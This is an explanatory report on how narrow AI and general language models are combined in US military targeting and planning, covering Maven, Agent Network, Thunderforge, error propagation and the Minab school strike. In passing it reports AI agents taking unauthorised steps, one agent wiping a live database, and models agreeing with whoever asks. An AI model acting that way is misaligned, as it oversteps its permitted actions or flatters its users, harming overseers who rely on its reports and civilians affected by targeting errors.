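# How Combining Narrow and General AI Changes the Speed and Decisions of War

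## Narrow AI, general AI and how a military decision is made

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work armed forces would otherwise need people to do, such as looking, reading, calculating or judging. For most of its history, it consisted of programs that each did a single job. In the 2020s armed forces also began to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read reports, draft plans and write computer code. They are now combining these models with the older programs. The older programs mostly speed up seeing and shooting, while language models can help with the steps in between, where a staff interprets what the sensors have found and a commander decides what to do.

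### Three kinds of AI

Narrow AI is a system built for one task, such as marking vehicles in drone video or assigning interceptors to incoming missiles. Such a system can be much faster than a person at its own task and useless at any other. The vehicle detector, for example, cannot explain why a column of trucks has stopped short of a river.

General-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of cognitive work. An intelligence officer might give it two hundred overnight reports in three languages and ask for one page on what an enemy brigade seems to be preparing. A planner could use the same model to draft a course of action, which is a proposed plan of which forces do what and when.

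Human-level general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work. No armed force has it. In a military headquarters, a single AGI system could do any officer's job as well as the officer does, even when the enemy tries something new.

People define AGI differently, and the wording has started to matter in US law. The annual defense act that became law on 18 December 2025 creates a Pentagon committee to forecast AI's development, with a report due to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The committee's work includes AGI, but the act doesn't define the term, as the legal publication Lawfare points out. An earlier version of the bill referred to systems with "the potential to match or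 exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop (2025), a news site that covers defense technology, used a stricter definition from IBM, under which AGI would match or exceed human beings "across any task". A system could meet the bill's definition years before it met IBM's. The bill's definition is also looser because it includes the words "the potential to", so a model might qualify for what it could do with better tools or training.

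As of December 2026, the strongest general models outperform human experts on some tasks, including hard mathematics problems and much programming, but are unreliable on others. They still fail at many long, loosely specified jobs that a competent professional would finish, and AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) sometimes take steps that nobody authorised. A military headquarters has both kinds of work. Models already match or exceed people, at least on speed, at condensing a thousand pages before the morning briefing. They do not yet match people at working out what a wary opponent will do next week, partly from reports which that opponent has planted.

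### One target, six steps

Much of the argument about AI and the speed of war concerns targeting, which American doctrine describes in detail. Deliberate targeting, one of two kinds described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), deals with targets that planners know about in advance. It has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage, and it is slow. Most parts of a US force plan about 72 to 96 hours ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and an air headquarters usually has five daily strike orders in preparation at once, each at a different stage.

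Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late to be included in the plan. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which soldiers call the kill chain. The six steps grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. He said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface (*Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000).

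In a hypothetical case, a truck carrying a ballistic missile drives into an orchard. Before anyone sees it, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the campaign, has decided how high mobile launchers rank as targets, what evidence is enough to identify one, and which subordinates may approve a strike.

In the find step, a drone films a long vehicle under trees, and detection software may draw a box around it. Staff in the air operations centre then decide whether to discard the detection, keep looking, pass it to the slower deliberate targeting process or pursue it now.

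In the **fix** stage, the staff turn more sensors on the vehicle to identify it and locate it exactly. If that means taking a reconnaissance aircraft off another job, the centre's staff can often make the decision, but the air commander may have to. The staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay.

**Track.** Operators keep it in view. If they lose it under a bridge, they go back to fixing it and perhaps to finding it.

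**Target.** The staff check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and an aircraft, and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. The strike then needs approval. The joint force commander can delegate the authority to approve it to the air commander, who can pass it to the director of the operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. If the launcher is so close to an apartment block that the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Air Force notes that this step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements.

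**Engage.** The order goes to an aircrew. The crew and their controllers confirm that the vehicle is hostile, and the crew release the weapon.

**Assess.** Analysts look at what happened and recommend whether to strike again.

The steps can overlap. An armed drone that spots the launcher itself may find and fix it almost at once. Authority also differs for planned targets, because the crew flying the mission normally hold the authority to engage once the commander has approved the list. A statement that "a human makes the decision" could therefore refer to the person who set the priorities, confirmed the identification, approved the strike or released the weapon, and AI can change each of these jobs separately. Where civilians may die, a 2018 Joint Chiefs rule bars commanders from deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The rule was written with casualty estimates in mind,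 but it would apply equally to a score from an AI model.

### The OODA loop

The kill chain describes an attack on one target. For decisions in general, soldiers use the OODA loop, a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot: observe, orient, decide, act, then observe the result and begin again. In the launcher example, the drone's video is the observation, the staff's view of what the vehicle is doing there is the orientation, the approval is the decision and the strike is the act.

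The popular version of Boyd's OODA loop is about speed. Michael Raska's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (RSIS, 2025) summarizes it as getting through the four steps faster and more effectively than the adversary, but adds that Boyd also cared about adaptability. The operations-research society INFORMS (2010) complained that people often reduce Boyd's work to the claim that the shorter loop always wins, and noted that Boyd detested such simplifications. People simplify the theory partly because Boyd never published it at length and left mainly briefing slides.

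Boyd first defined the loop on paper in the last of those briefings, which he finished revising in January 1996. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), by someone who helped prepare the slides, reports that the main quarrel was over which arrows inside the box marked "Orient" should be solid, which should be dashed, and which way they should point. Boyd eventually connected everything in the box to everything else.

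The popular version of Boyd's loop leaves out the contents of the orientation box. Orientation includes a person's inherited make-up, culture and experience, new information, and the work of breaking all this down and recombining it. Boyd held that orientation governs the other three steps, including what people notice. An analyst who knows that an enemy leaves inflatable decoys in orchards and keeps the real launchers in barns will see different things in a video than an analyst who doesn't.

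A side can therefore be fast and still lose. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which side B has the inherently faster loop but misunderstands the situation and acts in ways that help side A. In Boyd's terms, A is quicker because it controls the pace and shape of events.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports critics' argument that the loop fits a dogfight but adds little on insurgencies or nuclear brinkmanship, and that it is too vague to test. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt. On either view, the loop provides a useful vocabulary but is not evidence that the faster side wins.

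Johnson argues that automation helps when information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable, and that people matter more as AI spreads because command in war offers neither condition. This is persuasive about the narrow systems Johnson mainly had in mind. A vehicle detector observes and an interceptor program helps to act, but neither does anything like orientation. General-purpose models have since changed the question, because they are meant to relate a new report to a large body of background knowledge. Judging whether they do this well enough against an enemy who is trying to mislead them requires evidence, not a definition of "machine".

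### Speed, tempo and quality

Claims that AI "speeds up war" do not distinguish between the speed of one step, the tempo of the whole force and the quality of the decision. An example with invented numbers helps to separate them. Finding the launcher takes 10 minutes, fixing its position takes 10, checking and approving the strike takes 40, and getting a weapon there takes 20. Tracking happens during these steps and adds no time, so the total is 80 minutes. The launcher's crew need 60 minutes to set up, fire and drive away.

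Better detection software now cuts the first step from 10 minutes to one, but the whole sequence takes 71 minutes and the launcher still escapes.

Tempo is the rate at which a force completes whole cycles of deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. Here it changes only if the total time falls below the hour. If the staff also halve the 40 minutes of checking and approval, the total falls to 51 minutes and the strike arrives in time.

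Quality is whether the decision was good given what people could have known: whether the vehicle was a launcher, whether the strike was lawful, and whether it served the commander's purpose. The 20 minutes the staff saved may have been waste, or may have been when somebody would have noticed the apartment block. According to Air Force doctrine, a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because there is less time to coordinate, and commanders have to weigh harm to civilians, fire on their own side, duplicate attacks and poorly chosen weapons against the danger of letting the target go.

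Speed doesn't have to make decisions worse, though. If better detection saves a staff nine minutes, commanders can choose to act sooner or have the staff use the time to review the video again. The second review improves the decision and leaves the tempo unchanged.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. A missile-defence battery has a human on the loop if it fires on anything matching its criteria while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, through doubt, distraction or lack of time, the battery fires, whereas a weapon with a human in the loop would not. Neither term indicates how carefully the person reviews each decision, so an officer who approves a strike every few seconds is as much in the loop as one who spends an hour on each.

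A decision-support system recommends targets or plans, and a person makes the decision. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for targeting and command, is one example. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Which category a system falls into has little to do with how sophisticated it is. A general-purpose model that drafts an entire air campaign is decision support, while a fairly simple drone that circles until a radar switches on and then dives at it is an autonomous weapon.

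Johnson doubts that the machine's prediction and the person's judgement can be kept separate in practice, as they can in theory, because the two tend to merge into a continuum. If the software selects which forty of four thousand vehicles an officer sees, it has made part of the decision before the officer begins.

### Hyperwar

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, took the trend to its limit in an article called "On Hyperwar". *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, also by Husain and Allen, explains that "hyperwar" in the Second World War meant a war with many theatres across the globe. Allen and Husain redefined it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes next to no time. People would give broad instructions, and machines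 would plan, carry out and adapt the operation through thousands of separate decisions.

Their case rests on the limits of human attention. People can make only so many decisions before they need rest, whereas a force can copy software as often as it likes. Machines could also coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, which would let a small force mass at one point, strike and scatter before a larger one could respond.

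The supporting evidence came from narrow AI. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, cites programs that read chest X-rays better than radiologists and a 2020 dogfighting contest, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which AI easily beat a human F-16 pilot. Husain acknowledges that people questioned whether the rules were fair. Johnson raises a more fundamental objection in a shorter version of the 2022 article for CSIS, arguing that such contests have fixed parameters, while in war an adversary tries to change the rules. The hyperwar thesis also treats the loop mainly as a matter of speed. Removing people does shorten the cycle, but Boyd's slower, better-oriented side A could still win, and missiles would still take time to reach their targets.

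In an interview in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that pulling the trigger might still need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. Asked what would decide a hyperwar, he included the balance between people and machines, but gave no rule for finding it. Reducing human control too far too soon would put transparency and safety at risk, he said, while keeping too much would leave a force exposed to an enemy with a faster decision loop.

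## How general models are joined to single-task systems

The US military has combined narrow programs that label images and rank weapons, databases that supply background information, and a language model, the newest part, which processes text and the other programs' output. Nobody has built the machine that Allen and Husain imagined, which would plan and run a whole operation by itself.

The main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to find and name objects in drone video using computer vision software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days searching such video for tiny anomalies. The software was meant to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

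### The parts of Maven

It is easiest to think of Maven as four parts behind one screen.

| Part | Input | Output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision models | Drone video and satellite images | Labelled boxes around objects | A launcher goes unmarked, or a tractor gets the label "launcher" |
| Data layer | Those labels, plus radar, intercepted signals, reports and unit positions | One shared map | The map shows an old record, or joins two records that belong to different things |
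| Ranking algorithm | A target that a user has selected, and the available aircraft and weapons | A ranked list of ways to strike it | The list is sound but the target is wrong |
| Language model | Documents, detections and a user's question | Answers, patterns and draft plans | The answer is fluent and false |

Project Maven's vision models initially worked poorly in Somalia, one of the first places the project tried them. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described the problems in an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software assessed each frame of video separately, so an object's label flickered as the software found it in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything in view. The analysts soon stopped using the software, and returned to it only after the project sent someone who knew their work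 to sit with them and adjust it. The model later found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, the Americans' detectors were not suited to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the software overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). A detector's accuracy figure therefore holds only for conditions like those in its training images.

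Better detectors would not have been enough. Stanley called the project's founding idea correct but insufficient, because analysts were still working with PowerPoint slides and eight separate screens. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said staff spent about 97% of their hours collecting data and 3% analysing it. His remarks appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The data layer addressed this problem. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

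Merging feeds involves judgement as well as connecting them technically. If a drone films a truck in an orchard and a receiver picks up a military radio from roughly the same place, the system or its user has to decide whether the radio is in the truck. If they match the two wrongly, the map shows a farmer's truck carrying a missile unit's radio.

After a user selects a target, the ranking algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike. In Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same software. The algorithm does not check whether the target was identified correctly, so if a tractor has been mistaken for a launcher, it will still find the quickest aircraft to strike it.

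The language model handles the tasks that the other parts do not. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models, help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, and develop courses of action. Palantir, which built most of the platform, supplies several tools for this work. According to company documents that CSIS reviewed, one lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. A language model also searches the disclosure rules in a tool for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

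In the hypothetical orchard, the parts would work together roughly as follows. A vision model puts a yellow box around the long vehicle, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The data layer places the vehicle on a map beside earlier reports, nearby aircraft and the apartment block. An officer asks the language model whether vehicles of this kind have used the orchard before. The model searches a month of detections and returns four nights on which one arrived, then left before dawn towards the same quarry. It then drafts two courses of action: strike now, or follow the vehicle and perhaps find the missile store. If the officer chooses to strike, the ranking algorithm lists the aircraft.

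No vision model could have produced the remark about the quarry, which is also the hardest output to check. An officer can see whether a box on a video contains a truck, but would have to go through the month of detections to confirm the pattern.

Bateman and Manson report that every US combatant command has Maven, and that in the war with Iran computer vision found the targets while the language model sped up the process around them. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of October 2026 opened the system to all Marine Corps commands, and that officials use it to process about six million pages of text a day. That is far more than any staff could read. How accurately the model handles those pages is much less clear, because most of the public detail about its role comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations and from people who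 worked on the project.

The language model is also the easiest part to swap. Anthropic's Claude filled this role first, but the Pentagon began removing it after a dispute over contract terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by that month. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have taken over without disrupting operations (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). The screen looks the same after a swap, but the new model will make different mistakes, so users cannot rely on what they learned about the old one.

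### Why neither kind is enough alone

Engineers can measure how well a vehicle detector works by testing it on ten thousand images whose contents they know and counting the mistakes. But the detector gets no information beyond the image, so it can't use a report that the enemy has bought inflatable decoys.

A language model can use the report about decoys, but on its own it has no live data from the battlefield and may get an exact calculation wrong. It is also much harder to test than a single-task system, because users can ask it anything and ten thousand test questions would not cover what they will ask in a war.

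Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a language model cannot avoid making things up when a task needs more computing steps than its tokens allow, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). A token is the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes, and the model performs a limited number of operations for each one. Sikka cites the time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science which implies that some problems need more steps than others, however clever the program. The limit is real for a model that must answer briefly and unaided. But a model that works at greater length has more steps available, and one that can call a fuel calculator doesn't have to compute the fuel at all. Sikka's argument therefore supports joining language models to other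 programs more than it supports keeping them out of headquarters.

Many general models can now interpret images, but a small specialised program is usually faster and cheaper for detecting objects in drone video. The detector has to examine every frame from every drone, often on a small computer with a poor radio link. This division of labour may change as general models get cheaper. According to Manson in the interview with Hendrix, Cukor argued that the technology behind language models would eventually help with computer vision too.

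### A general model that runs simulations

In Maven the language model mostly receives what narrow programs have already produced. In other designs it tells them what to do.

The contractor Scale AI is working on a planning project called Thunderforge. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) gives the company's reasoning, which is that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Scale wants teams of AI agents to draft plans and then run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test the assumptions. Commanders would get a probability for each outcome, and the agents would revise the plan as the situation changed.

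A language model might propose moving a brigade across a strait in three days. The plan may read well but be impossible because the port can unload only four ships at a time. A simulator that includes the port's capacity will show this, and the model can then try five days or a second port. The simulator could not have suggested the second port, because it only calculates the consequences of the plan it receives.

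Simulations introduce their own errors. If the agents assume the enemy has 40 anti-ship missiles when it has 200, every run will contain that mistake, even if there are a thousand runs. The result will also look better supported than a guess because it comes with a percentage. Varying the assumptions widely helps, but only if somebody thinks to vary the one that is wrong.

Thunderforge is in testing. In January 2026, Tadross and Jonker described today's systems as prototypes and wrote about what the agents "will be designed" to do. Both work for the company that hopes to sell the finished system. Maven is moving in the same direction, as Stanley said in September that it was expanding into modelling and simulation (ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*).

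### Agents that search without being asked

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced the Agent Network project. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The contractors include Palantir and the smaller company Lumbra, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

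MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agent network's first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Defense Department also wants units to draw agents from one shared network instead of each building its own.

An officer using Maven's assistant asks a question and gets an answer. With Agent Network, software would choose what to bring to the officer's attention. This could help a lot when nobody thinks to ask about something important. It would also make omissions harder to notice, because an officer who receives three options without having asked a question can't tell what the agents passed over.

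The Pentagon announced Agent Network while it was still under development and planned to test and evaluate it operationally as it was fielded. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Washington Technology that such systems had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and that one company's agent had wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

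Combining sources can also expose sensitive information, even when every answer is right. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to government for Broadcom, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. A user asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points, which no single document contained and nobody has classified.

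### A general model in charge of uncrewed vehicles

A commander might one day tell a general model to search a strait for landing craft. The model would divide the water into areas, assign boats and drones to them, and move others when one reported a contact. Each vehicle would run its own narrow software for steering, avoiding collisions and recognising ships. It would need this software because an enemy can jam the radio link, leaving each vehicle with only its own programs and its last instructions.

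This combination is still a proposal, though parts of it are in testing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Swarm Forge, a project for AI-powered swarms (the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*). Stanley describes Swarm Forge as a semi-autonomous system in testing and doesn't mention a general model giving the orders. The Pentagon has since picked 25 companies for its second round, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

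The narrow systems are a bigger obstacle than one might expect. Manson told Bateman about two secretive American weapons, a ship-launched drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash, and said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on such drones. Engineers fed Maven's models a great deal of data on Chinese vessels, and the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. It was then very hard to get the models to run on many different vehicles, partly because some manufacturers preferred their own software. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson reports that Maven's algorithms have reached some autonomous boats, but she still calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool".

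Some planners would accept poor recognition at sea. They argued to Manson that once war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave, everything in a given area of water is the enemy, so detecting that something is there is enough. A general model would make this riskier in one respect, because a mistake that would otherwise affect one boat's actions could misdirect others. If a boat reports a fishing vessel as a destroyer to a model that coordinates forty boats, the model may send ten more toward it.

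### Models that write the narrow tools

A general model can also produce the narrow program. In Ukraine in 2022, contractors' engineers had to retrain a detector that had trouble with snow. A coding agent could in principle collect the images, then retrain, test and deliver the detector overnight.

No official has confirmed that the government uses coding agents for Maven's software, but CSIS thinks it is possible. It points to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who in March 2026 praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding. His comments suggest interest in these tools but don't show that Maven uses them.

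Small office tools, by contrast, are in daily use. TechRadar's *Le Pentagone déploie plus de 20 000 agents IA par semaine* reports that Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents on unclassified networks in under five weeks, using a Google tool that needs no programming. Popular ones draft after-action reports or analyse images. Staff ran about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, so many of the agents must do almost nothing. Others are clearly useful. An Army team working in a tent at Fort Campbell built one that cut a cyber-security job from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reports. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported that technical experts sat with US Transportation Command staff during the Iran war and prototyped dozens of apps.

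Most of these office agents are general models instructed to do one job. Their use is narrow, but they fail as general models do, by inventing details in plausible reports. An ordinary program written by a coding agent, by contrast, does the same thing every time. This makes it easier to test, but if it converts map coordinates wrongly, it will do so for every target until somebody finds the fault.

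### How errors pass along the chain

All these designs pass the output of one program to another, and errors travel with it. Take three steps with invented accuracies. A vision model labels an object correctly 90% of the time, the data layer attaches the right records 95% of the time, and a language model summarises the result correctly 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, and a mistake at any of them spoils the result, the share of correct outputs is

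0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812, or about 81%.

Each step seems fairly accurate on its own, but about 188 of every 1,000 outputs would contain an error. An intelligence official told Manson that the combined system makes 5,000 targets a day possible. At that volume, about 939 outputs a day would contain an error. These error figures are illustrative, not estimates of Maven's accuracy, and people may reject a wrong output before it leads to a strike.

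Even a large improvement in one component can leave staff with more errors if they also produce more outputs. If the vision model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the chain is right about 89% of the time and makes 107 errors in 1,000 outputs. But if the staff use the new system to produce 5,000 outputs, they get about 533 errors, nearly three times as many as the old system made in 1,000.

If the steps are not independent, the number of errors in 1,000 outputs can still only lie between 100 and 200. If the three steps never fail on the same case, 80% of outputs are right. If the later steps fail only on cases that the vision model has already got wrong, 90% are right. Overlap between failures has a larger effect on how easily errors are detected than on how many there are. When an outdated record leads both the person checking the label and the language model writing the summary to the same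 error, their agreement looks like confirmation.

Before the US missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. Satellite images showed that walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Because the targeting record was outdated, every later step could work as designed and still identify the school as a military target.

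### Using the general model as a check

A general model could also correct an earlier error, a possibility the arithmetic leaves out. It can compare a database entry with recent images, news reports and maps, and flag that a supposed barracks has a playground. A vision model that only finds vehicles would not detect the playground, and no analyst has time to make these comparisons for thousands of sites.

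Some Central Command staff seem to have assumed that Maven already did this. Officials told Bloomberg that personnel had relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation (Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026)). Sankar disputes the account and thinks human error is the more likely cause. Palantir also says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

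After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Nobody has published how many errors the new checks catch.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a checking model catches 60% of the 188 wrong outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 812 right ones. It would flag about 113 real errors and 41 false ones, and miss 75 errors, far fewer than the original 188. The staff would have 154 cases to investigate, and they would not know which of the other 846 outputs were the 75 remaining errors.

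How close a checker gets to 60% depends mostly on whether it has information that the rest of the chain lacks. A model that reads only the outdated database will agree with it. This is presumably why Central Command has also added more open-source material, such as signs of civilian activity around a site. Asking a model to check its own answer, a safeguard Manson mentioned to Bateman, is weaker for the same reason. Manson also noted that these models tend to agree with whoever is asking. A second company's model might do better, and using one is now practical because Maven can use several models. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the second model may miss the same things as the first.

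Maven can flag an outdated entry but cannot change it in the military's authoritative database, The Yeshiva World notes. The restriction makes sense because a model that could rewrite the database could also put false entries into it. But it means a person still has to read the warning, agree with it and correct the entry, which is the step that failed after 2019.

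## How much faster targeting and planning have become

Published figures for how much AI speeds up military work range from about a third to roughly a thousandfold. The range is wide partly because the figures measure different things: the staff in a targeting cell, the targets on a list, the targets struck, or the plans drafted. Most come from officials or vendors describing their own systems, and only a few come from tests in which someone also did the same job without AI.

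### Twenty people instead of two thousand

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US cell for time-critical targets (those that will escape unless struck soon) had more than 2,000 staff. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has since matched the cell's performance with about 20 people using Maven, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps did this in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and shoot. They worked in simulations at first and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets.

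If the two cells performed equally well, the newer one needed a hundredth of the people to work at the same pace. This saves labour, but to strike a hundred times as many targets, 2,000 people with Maven would also need far more guns, aircraft and ammunition.

Outsiders can't easily check what "performance" covered. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023, but the study was about how the corps built the software. It leaves out details of Maven's use because Maven is a working military system. A later CSET paper, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), credits the figure to a joint analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It dates the achievement to 2022, whereas CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

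The baseline is also twenty years old, so the gain includes two decades of improvements in satellites and networks. The result comes from an exercise, with no real enemy. The count of 20 people also leaves out the help they had from developers. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and soldiers could ask the developers to improve an algorithm when changing weather made it less accurate. Still, the saving would be remarkable even if it were a tenth as large, with 200 people doing the work of 2,000.

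Tech Brew later attributed this exercise result to the war with Iran, which began years afterward. It said that AI there "apparently" helped to cut the job from 2,000 analysts to about 20.

### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

Manson's book on Maven claims that computer vision raised American capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000.

CSIS attributes the figure of a fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's computer vision work. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, also attributes it to one official there. The news site Hvylya, which relied on an extract in WIRED, attributes it to "officials". The best-known figure for what language models add to targeting may therefore come from one person, whose agency helped build the system.

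Reports also disagree about what the official was counting. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) says Maven could "process" 1,000 targets a day and later 5,000. The review says America can "identify and hit" 5,000, and Hvylya describes its forces as "hitting" that many. CSIS describes the gain only as an increase in targeting speed.

A daily target count can refer to targets flagged, confirmed, approved or struck, and these numbers can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 5,000 objects in a day, analysts confirm 1,500 as military, lawyers and commanders approve 600, and aircraft strike 400 before nightfall. A journalist could truthfully call any of these the number of targets the system handled. Only the last is the number of strikes, and it depends on how many aircraft are available as well as on the software.

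### What the Iran campaign adds

The war with Iran allows a partial check, because US officials gave running totals of what they had struck. The first 24 hours brought more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS. By about 11 March, the twelfth day, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, put the total at 5,500 in an update that CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the figure for the whole air campaign in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*: 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of

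13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 a day.

The pace fell as the war went on, from an average of about 460 targets a day up to Cooper's update to about 290 over the remaining 26 days. Planners had probably worked through many of the targets they had prepared in advance, and aircrews and weapons also have limits, so slower software is an unlikely explanation.

All of these rates are far below 5,000. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* separately claims that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, which would be 500 a day. The campaign is not evidence for the 5,000 figure, but Manson's official could still be right if the figure refers to targets processed. Part of a headquarters' job is to reject bad targets, so it might examine 5,000 candidates and strike 340 of them.

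The 2003 invasion of Iraq also casts doubt on the starting point of "fewer than 100" targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the tempo of the first day in Iran was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq. *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an article about Manson's book, calls the first day "nearly double" the scale of the Iraq attack. Either comparison implies that American forces struck roughly 500 targets a day in 2003, without Maven. CSIS nevertheless describes the 1,000 targets in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

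Both comparisons could be right if they refer to different kinds of target. A force can open a war with hundreds of strikes on sites that its staff have spent months or years studying. Finding new targets each day once the war has started is much harder, and "fewer than 100" may refer to those new targets. If so, the number of strikes on the first day in Iran reflects the size of the prepared list more than how fast anyone could add to it. Some entries on that list were certainly old, since the strike on the school in Minab was based on an outdated record.

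The mix of targets fits this reading. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. Factories don't move, so an analyst can prepare a strike on one long before a war. Hitting a missile launcher before it moves is a much better test of speed, but the published totals don't separate fixed targets from mobile ones.

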